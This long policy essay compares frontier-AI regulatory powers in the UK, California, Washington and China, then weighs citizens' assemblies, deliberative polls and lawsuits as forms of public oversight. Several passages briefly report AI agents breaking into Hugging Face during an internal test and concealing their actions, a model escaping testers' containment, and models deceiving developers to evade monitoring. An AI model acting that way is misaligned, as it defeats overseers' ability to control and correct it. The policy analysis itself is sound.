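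Testers with access still need to know what to look for. A company that has to submit safety evidence before release must explain why it thinks the model is safe and show the supporting results. The regulator can then accept the argument, ask for more evidence or refuse the release. Without this duty, the regulator has to build a case against the model with less time and fewer staff than the company has. The duty also needs to start before staff use the model internally, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

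A regulator can learn from an incident report which model was involved, what it did and whom it affected, and then decide whether to warn other companies, order a search of past records or suspend the model. Without reports, officials depend on the press and the company's goodwill. On September 4, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) wrote to the UK's AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

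When a public authority sets an enforceable threshold, the regulator compares a test result with it and decides whether extra safeguards or a pause have become compulsory. If the company sets the threshold, it can also change it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards for advanced AI and mandatory independent audits. They thought transparency would keep falling short without binding standards.

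A regulator with the authority to restrict or withdraw a model bases its decisions on everything it has learned. It can order measures milder than a ban, such as limiting the model to customers whose identity the company has checked. Without this authority, a regulator that finds a serious danger can only publish a warning or ask the company to act. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even a regulator with this authority can be too late if the company has already published the model's weights.

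### A tester without a regulator in the UK

No British regulator is responsible for frontier AI. AISI tests models with their developers' consent, while existing regulators deal with particular uses and harms, such as misuse of personal data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists this fragmentation among the problems with existing protections.

The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in November cover all five powers. The committee found no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory power to access models, no safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also found a lack of independent verification, weak controls on training and internal use, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate liability and redress, and poor protection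 for whistleblowers.

The committee called for targeted laws and regulation against known risks, and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A specific rule might require a company to run a certain test, and would become useless if the test went out of date. Under a general duty, the company works out which precautions are adequate, and a regulator or court judges whether it did enough. British workplace safety law has used a general duty since 1974, but such a duty is easier to apply to factories than to frontier AI because people largely agree on what a careful factory owner does. The committee also wanted a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention.

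The committee gave reasons to be cautious about granting AISI these statutory powers. It stressed that AISI is not a regulator and that its work has relied on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which the committee wanted to protect. A company might be less open with AISI if the same staff could fine it, and some researchers who would happily test models might not want to become inspectors.

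British powers would also be limited, whichever body held them. The committee noted that companies based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could require safety evidence from companies before they serve British customers, but inspecting a training run in California would be much harder, and a company that didn't want to comply could leave the British market.

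Ministers have been hesitant to legislate. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in a September letter to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material may lead to a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright law is also a poor substitute for safety regulation, because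 a developer that licensed all its training data could still build a dangerous model.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more worried when he answered Byrne's questions on November 30. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from a letter that AISI had just sent him. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

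Burnham's four principles were human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. Byrne thought they echoed his committee's report, and they do overlap with it on verification and rapid incident reporting. Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails before the UK takes over the G20 presidency. The committee had asked for more, because principles don't give officials the right to see a model.

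### Company frameworks and state checks in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, lets the largest developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish those frameworks, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow them. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

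A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives no official the power to order a company to delay or withdraw a model.

SB 53 may not require a company to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to conceal their actions, so a cautious company would report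 the incident, but another could argue that the increase in risk was not material.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, makes the case for starting with disclosure. Policymakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies a way to verify their claims.

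Verification depends partly on how detailed the frameworks are, one of the choices Ziosi and her co-writers want California to settle early. If a company promises only "appropriate" cybersecurity tests in its framework, hardly any conduct could breach it. If the company names the tests, the scores that trigger extra safeguards and the date by which it will repeat the tests, an official can compare those promises with the report it publishes at release. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI rested on such a comparison. This method catches companies that break or contradict their own commitments, but detecting that a company has sincerely chosen a bad test takes technical staff or an outside evaluator.

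The Carnegie paper also asks how officials should sort incident reports, since a small office that receives dozens about minor faults could miss the one describing a weakness that every developer's models share. It argues that California must strengthen its system of evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It describes SB 53 as a first step that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Some of the people involved in the paper now work for the bodies concerned: one writer at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI. These ties are no reason to dismiss the paper, but a reader might fairly want to hear the case for stricter rules from someone else.

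### Withdrawal without a licensing law in Washington

The federal government took almost the opposite course when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order instructed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. The government would have access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

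Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that serves the public can't quickly tell which users are citizens, which is probably why everyone lost access to the models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

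The public still can't judge whether the danger justified the export controls. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert-led evaluation. Cato also argued that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls, which the White House had not previously treated as a possible tool. Officials may have had good reasons they could not publish, but a secret report by named experts would have given a court or a congressional committee something to examine later.

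RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was next, confirming on June 26 that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The company objected to making such vetting standard practice in the long run.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. A developer that declines to join the voluntary framework has seen what happened to Anthropic, so it has good reason to wait for approval. People with different politics agree. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof of a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary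 "in name only".

Two interventions are a small basis for calling something a system, but they were enough to affect what any sensible developer would do next. Companies also lack the protections that a licensing law usually gives applicants, including published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers, who may read it or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is more urgent because AISI went 17 days without access. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. According to The Information, the administration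 was still refusing to release any by early November.

An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing through this order, because the order invoked no statute that allows such licensing, and that courts would quickly have blocked it. Export controls did not have this problem because Congress had already authorized them, although for a different purpose. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Making it mandatory would take an act of Congress, which could also supply the missing criteria and appeals.

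### Registration before launch in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approves AI services under published rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. These cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any popular chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register.

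The technical requirements, which Chinese authorities first issued in 2024 and later turned into a national standard, are unusually specific. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. It may refuse at most 5% of a set of legitimate questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The CAC's provincial office reviews the application before the national office decides. A company that builds its product on a registered model goes through a simpler procedure.

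Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can also suspend a service that breaks the rules or have a foreign one blocked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration is in effect licensing, and that the government has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may say. This seems a fair description for services offered to the public, since a company can't lawfully launch a chatbot without registering it.

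The CAC therefore has most of the powers that the Commons committee found missing in Britain, but it uses them mainly to control content. Most of the 31 risks concern content, including political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The measures also exempt research and internal use that a company does not offer to the public, so this registration system would not have covered a Chinese agent that escaped during an internal test, just as no British system covered OpenAI's agents.

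| Power | UK | California (SB 53) | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By consent, through AISI | No general right to test | By agreement, up to 30 days before release | Officials can inspect public services |
| Safety evidence before release | No duty | Published summaries at release | Voluntary, under an unpublished framework | Security assessment and registration |
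| Incident reports | No duty specific to frontier AI | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No general duty for frontier developers | Mainly through general cybersecurity rules |
| Enforceable thresholds | None | The company's own, which it must follow | A classified cyber benchmark | Public pass marks, mostly for content |
| Restriction or withdrawal | No power specific to frontier AI | Fines only | Export controls, with no licensing statute | Refusal, suspension or blocking |

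EU law gives the AI Office powers to obtain evidence from developers and restrict their models, which shows that a democracy can legislate such powers.

### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

If Parliament created these powers, it would have to decide what role AISI should have in relation to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in July that AISI was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identified a harm. ControlAI, a campaign group, would give AISI itself the authority to regulate frontier models and enforce safety standards.

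Combining the testing body and the regulator would save time and expertise. A tester who watched a model break out of a practice network could explain it directly to the official deciding whether to suspend the model, so important details wouldn't be lost in a summary. Few people can do this testing well, and two separate bodies would compete to hire them. A regulator with no testers of its own may also struggle to tell a good safety case from one that is only well written. The US highway safety agency is a precedent, since it both runs crash tests and sets safety standards for cars.

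Unlike crash testers, frontier AI testers depend on people telling them things. In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration wanted American pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power over them, agreed to collect the reports and remove the names. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might tell AISI about a strange result before a lawyer has approved the wording, but wait for that approval before telling an inspector.

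A combined body would also sometimes have to judge itself. AISI's test of Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations, and Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the summer's incidents included one reported by AISI. If AISI were the regulator, it would have to decide whether to penalize itself for failing to contain the model. It might also hesitate to publish evidence against a model it had approved a month earlier.

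Keeping AISI and the regulator separate but legally linked seems better than merging them or leaving them unconnected. The regulator would have the right to demand a model and could send AISI to test it. If AISI then gave a formal warning, the regulator would have to accept it or explain in writing within a few days why it would not. Companies would realize that what they told AISI could reach the regulator, so Parliament might promise not to fine a company that honestly and promptly reported its own mistake. American aviation uses a limited promise of this kind, which does not cover crimes or accidents. The arrangement would cost more than a single body, and a small country without an institute like AISI might reasonably decide to combine the two roles.

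### Objections to a regulator's veto

A regulator with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop a safe model, wherever the testers work. Evaluators often can't tell how dangerous a model is, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites immature safety standards as a reason some people would delay creating a frontier regulator. Poor evidence can also be a reason to delay releasing a model, if waiting is likely to improve the evidence.

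In the earlier release example, a dangerous model caused a loss 99 times the benefit of a safe one. Suppose experts put the probability of danger at 0.5%, low enough to favor release, and a month's delay for testing reduces the benefit of a safe model by a twelfth. Counting the full benefit as 1, the delay reduces it by about 0.08 on average (0.995 × 1/12), while a test certain to detect the danger would prevent an average loss of about 0.5 (0.005 × 99). The delay is therefore worthwhile if the testers have more than about a one in six chance of detecting a danger that exists. If the loss is only nine times the benefit, even a perfect test would prevent an average loss of just 0.045, less than the 0.08 lost to the delay, so the model should be released immediately.

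The calculation leaves out false alarms, and including them would make delay less attractive. It still suggests that a legislature could set a lower standard of evidence for a short hold than for a long ban. The hold could end automatically unless the regulator gave a specific reason to extend it.

A more practical complaint is that regulation is slow. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that industry standards shaped by experience adapt better than government licensing, which can become a barrier that protects incumbents. Regulators do move slowly compared with AI. Narayan reported AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that rate continued for two years, the tasks would become about 28 times as long, and a threshold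 written into a statute at the start would probably be useless by the end.

Parliament could avoid much of this by putting the goals in the statute and letting the regulator revise the thresholds. The Tony Blair Institute mentions giving ministers interim powers until a fuller law is ready. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small companies most of the cost. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie expects a single regulator for the underlying models to be less of a burden overall than the present system, which regulates only how people use AI. China's experience offers some reassurance about speed. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, less than a year and a half after its measures took effect, though that figure doesn't include how many applicants gave up or how long the others waited. AEI prefers learning from experience,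 which works well for common, mild faults, but a single failure of a frontier model could be much worse.

The objection that this power could be misused politically is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute points out that if the executive branch can block a company's revenue, it can extract concessions from the company. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may output.

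The June episode weakens this objection but does not remove it. The administration forced two AI models off the market without a statutory veto, so the lack of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic from political pressure. A law that listed the harms that justify an order and required written reasons could protect it better, but a bad law would make the pressure easier to apply.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats it as unclear whether weights count as speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. The Supreme Court set out what such protections require of a film censor in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, must prove that the film is unprotected, and can hold it back only briefly while a judge decides. Under similar rules,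 the Commerce Department would have had to take its evidence about Fable to a judge within days, in a closed hearing if the details were secret.

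## Public review through consultations, citizens' assemblies and courts

A judge reviewing the order against Fable could decide whether officials had enough evidence and the legal authority to act, but the ruling would not settle how much danger the public should accept in return for better AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this ...". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that trade, and that most people would refuse it if they had a say.

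Altman's trade-off is a choice about acceptable risk, so experts have no special authority to make it for everyone. They also cannot settle which harms matter most, who should bear them or how fast to proceed. A six-month delay might prevent a disaster, but it would keep a useful model from people who are ill now.

Legislatures usually make such choices, sometimes after an inquiry like the Commons committee's. But people vote on many issues at once, so politicians can't learn much from an election about how voters want them to handle AI.

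Opinion polls offer limited guidance on what the public wants. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain much of the spread. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast hasn't had to say which benefits they would give up, or what they would want if another country didn't slow down.

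### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to think about such trade-offs. Suppose a government asks one who should be allowed to use models that can find unknown flaws in software. The organizers would typically go through these steps:

1. **Selection by lot.** They write to several thousand households chosen at random. A few percent of the recipients usually volunteer, and a computer draws perhaps 100 members from among them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Organizers often pay members and cover travel and childcare, since otherwise people with little money or time would drop out.
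2. **Balanced evidence.** Members read a briefing and hear witnesses who disagree, such as a security researcher who wants wide access and a hospital manager who fears attacks. An advisory group with different views usually checks the briefing for bias, and members can often ask for more witnesses.
3. **Facilitated discussion.** Members talk in small groups. A trained facilitator keeps confident speakers from dominating and asks people to give reasons.
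4. **A vote.** Members draft recommendations and vote on each one, usually by secret ballot. They publish the results, often with the reasons of the minority.
5. **A formal response.** The government replies by a fixed date, accepting each recommendation or explaining why it won't.

Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organization DemNext, argues in the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies* that selection by lot changes people's incentives. Members can't run for re-election, so they have no campaign to finance and lobbyists have less to offer them.

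The lottery is imperfect because people who care about the subject are more likely to volunteer, and matching participants by age or region doesn't correct for that. A random draw of 100 people also has a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The people who maintain old hospital networks are a much smaller group, so the organizers would need to call them as witnesses.

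Whether a citizens' assembly changes anything seems to depend most on how the government and parliament respond to its recommendations. In 2017, 64% of the Irish Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee considered its recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate produced 149 proposals by June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some at once and his government weakened others. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals.

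Open consultations let anyone reply instead of choosing participants by lottery, so people with strong views or a financial interest are the most likely to respond. Suppose 40% of residents want stricter AI rules and are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. They will make up two-thirds of the responses, however many people respond. Consultations can still help officials find problems they overlooked, because one good comment from an engineer can be useful even if nobody else agrees with it. But officials can't use the number of comments to measure what the public wants.

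### Engaged California and the order that came first

California's experiment relied mostly on open participation. In May 2026, Governor Newsom launched the state's digital democracy program, Engaged California, statewide and invited every resident to give their views on AI. An earlier pilot had collected thousands of opinions on recovery from the Los Angeles fires and produced 19 recommendations.

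California published the AI report on October 13. According to the governor's announcement in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested bias tests before release, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box". Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, were among the partners developing the program.

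The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, and because the invitation was open, even a large number wouldn't make them representative. The themes are also very broad: hardly anyone opposes accountability, but it is difficult to choose how much to spend on it or which products to delay for it.

No decision can be traced to the report so far. According to the announcement, the recommendations would "help guide" policy, but the state had already passed the laws listed there, including SB 53 and SB 813. On September 18, almost four weeks before the report came out, the governor had also told state agencies to write AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November he announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting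 even stronger*). The September order probably influenced those steps more than the residents did. The agencies could still show that the report had some influence by publishing which rules they changed because of it.

The essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning, based on online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore, that large numbers of people can take part without having any real influence unless an institution has committed to act.

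### Measuring opinions before and after deliberation

A deliberative poll combines features of an assembly and a survey. Researchers at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruit a representative sample and give everyone a questionnaire. Participants then read a briefing, talk in small groups and question experts before answering the same questions again. Researchers can use a control group that doesn't deliberate to check whether opinions would have changed anyway. Participants don't have to agree on recommendations, which reduces the pressure to conform.

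The best-known results come from deliberative polls that eight Texas electric utilities held with their customers between 1996 and 1998. On average, 52% of customers were willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy before deliberating, the near-even split an ordinary poll would have found, and 84% were willing afterward. The utilities went on to invest in wind power.

Meta has paid for the largest deliberations of this kind on digital technology. In 2022, it ran a forum with the Stanford lab on bullying in virtual reality, in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, with more than 1,000 participants each. Participants in the 2023 forum, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered the same questionnaires before and after deliberating.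 Afterward, most were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it.

These answers are useful, but Meta chose the questions and did not ask whether it should build more powerful models. It also did not commit to following the results. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, praises the method but wants a permanent institution instead of one-off pilots.

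Two British citizens' juries show more clearly how members of the public can handle a technical trade-off. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator helped set up the juries, each with 18 people who met for five days. The organizers described AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, and the jurors voted on which they preferred for each use. They favored accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered as much or more for hiring and criminal justice. Specialists had measured the systems' accuracy, so the jurors didn't need to. The juries appear to have had a modest effect, since the regulator drew on them in its 2020 guidance, which tells organizations to fit their explanations to the setting.

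Taiwan is a stronger case. In March 2024 its digital ministry selected about 450 people from those who had answered text messages sent to random phone numbers. They met online in small groups to discuss fraud and false information, including advertisements with celebrity deepfakes. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities. Tang, the minister at the time, cites this assembly in *Who controls AI?* (2026) when asked how to make people feel that AI is happening with them. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the law might have passed without the assembly, but the ministry did have somewhere to send the results.

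AI companies' own consultations have produced less. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a model, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But Landemore complains that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 "constitution" for Claude with a small internal team and a few outside experts. OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public input, and she says this "never amounted to anything close" to what the company's reach could support. She advised that program, so she knows it well but may also be more disappointed than most.

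### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

The United Nations has a forum on AI policy that a citizens' assembly could report to. In August 2025, the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue is meant to build agreement among countries. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

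About 30 organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, support the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of the dialogue. The campaign released a white paper in July, held events in Geneva and, on July 31, published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

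The campaign has not yet changed a UN decision, and it was still recommending steps to set up a citizens' track after the first dialogue had ended. Even if it succeeds, citizens would advise a dialogue that has no power over AI companies. A government that sponsored the track could make it more useful by promising to answer the citizens' recommendations at the next session. Without such a promise, the track would probably resemble the EU's Advisory Forum on AI, which is also advisory, but the track would have even less connection to an enforcement body.

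### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want citizens to help with a harder problem, which is that no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the US or China. American companies and officials can resist regulation by pointing to China, so the race between companies and the race between countries reinforce each other. The essay appeared on September 23, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

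Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a "stag hunt", a game named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag but will settle for the hare if they expect someone else to leave. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

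Suppose a company gains 10 if everyone holds back, 4 if it races, and nothing if it holds back while another company races. It should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 80% sure of each one (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Companies that have only a little doubt about each rival can therefore end up in a race that none of them wants.

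On this view, the players need assurance, meaning a way to verify that others are holding back and a witness that all of them trust. Evaluators with employee-like access could verify this. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the companies, and use risk thresholds that the companies wrote, "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". METR's experience supports their argument. After Anthropic's redactions to the November report, a Chinese official would have little reason to accept the published conclusion, and a rival company would not know whether Anthropic's threshold was as strict as its own.

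One proposal is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and of national governments. It could set a common standard that none of the competitors had written. Members might decide, for example, that no company should let AI automate most of its research until outside testers can reliably detect sabotage. The assembly couldn't check whether a company was complying, so it would still depend on evaluators, ideally from several countries.

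Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for using randomly selected citizens to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026, Landemore proposed a faster process with three tiers. AI models would first consult a very large number of people and, within months, draft a statement of what the world wants from AI. Human participants would then test and revise the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could amend or replace the earlier results.

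### Is the race really a stag hunt?

The argument depends on what the players want. Suppose that, in the numbers above, a company gained 12 by racing while everyone else held back. It would then gain most from breaking an agreement when it was sure that others would keep it, so a trusted witness would only make cheating more attractive. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Some powerful people seem to see the race this way. Hendrix quotes President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, evidence that China is slowing down won't reassure him. Landemore and Tang could reply that he is mistaken about his own interests, since a lead is worth little if it ends in disaster for everyone. But the assembly would then have to persuade him of this as well as assure him about China.

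A week before the joint essay, Tang compared AI pledges to the period before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026). Companies changed their refrigerants in earnest only once the treaty set a date for ending the old ones, and she concluded that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which suggests that assurance works better when combined with a penalty.

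### Objections to letting an assembly decide

Frontier AI is technically difficult, and the members of a citizens' assembly would mostly be beginners. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk to bear, and to reviewing after an incident whether institutions acted legitimately. It can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. The essay would not have an assembly diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge. This division seems right, and the British juries are evidence that ordinary people can decide questions of values and risk when specialists describe the options clearly.

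Citizens' assemblies are slow compared with AI progress, which is a problem even for questions about values. The French convention took about nine months. At the rate of progress AISI reported, by the end of a similar assembly models could reliably complete cyber tasks about three and a half times as long as when it began. An assembly should therefore avoid recommendations about particular models. It could say which harms justify a pause and leave regulators to apply that standard to new models.

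Secrecy is harder to deal with, because much of the evidence about biological weapons is too dangerous to share with hundreds of strangers from many countries. American courts have a partial solution in criminal trials, where a judge can let the jury see an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. Evaluators could likewise tell an assembly how likely a model is to help an attacker, and how bad the result could be, without explaining how the attack works. But members would have to trust whoever wrote the summary. A summary agreed by experts from rival countries would deserve more trust than one from a company, although the experts might take a long time to agree.

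Whoever sets an assembly's agenda can determine much of the result. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, doubts that AI safety would come up in most countries' assemblies. It also warns that a one-off assembly could fix opinions too early. A world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change was not, and later politicians could have used that conclusion as an excuse. Letting members add their own questions would help with the first problem, and repeating the assembly every year or two would help with the second.

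Landemore suggests that AI companies run the first tier of the consultation on their own chatbots. This would give them even more control over the agenda, a danger she acknowledges. An investigation by *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A summary written by such a model could make the world's opinions look more alike than they are. Landemore hopes that using several models would leave a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control all of them.

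A global assembly would also have no power to enforce its decisions, though countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. Landemore compares its authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She admits that many governments violate the declaration every day. It also gained its influence slowly, while the people who want to pace frontier AI think they have only a few years.

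Making a global assembly independent of governments would make that problem worse. If its 1,000 members were drawn in proportion to population, around 170 would come from China, 180 from India and only about 40 from the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. The US Congress is unlikely to accept limits set by the assembly, and some members from authoritarian countries could not safely disagree with their governments in public. The organizers could give each region a fixed number of seats and keep votes secret, but each change would weaken the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

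The practical obstacles are smaller. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of selection by lot, the EU has held ten citizens' panels with around 2,000 people in total from across its member states, so interpreting between many languages evidently works. It might be better to start with national assemblies than with a global one. Two or three governments could give their assemblies the same question and evidence, and promise in advance to respond. If assemblies in Britain, Japan and Brazil agreed on a limit, their governments would have some reason to write it into law.

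### What citizens can ask a judge to do

Citizens usually have to wait for someone in power to convene an assembly, but they can start a lawsuit themselves, and the defendants have to answer it.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could one day destroy humanity.

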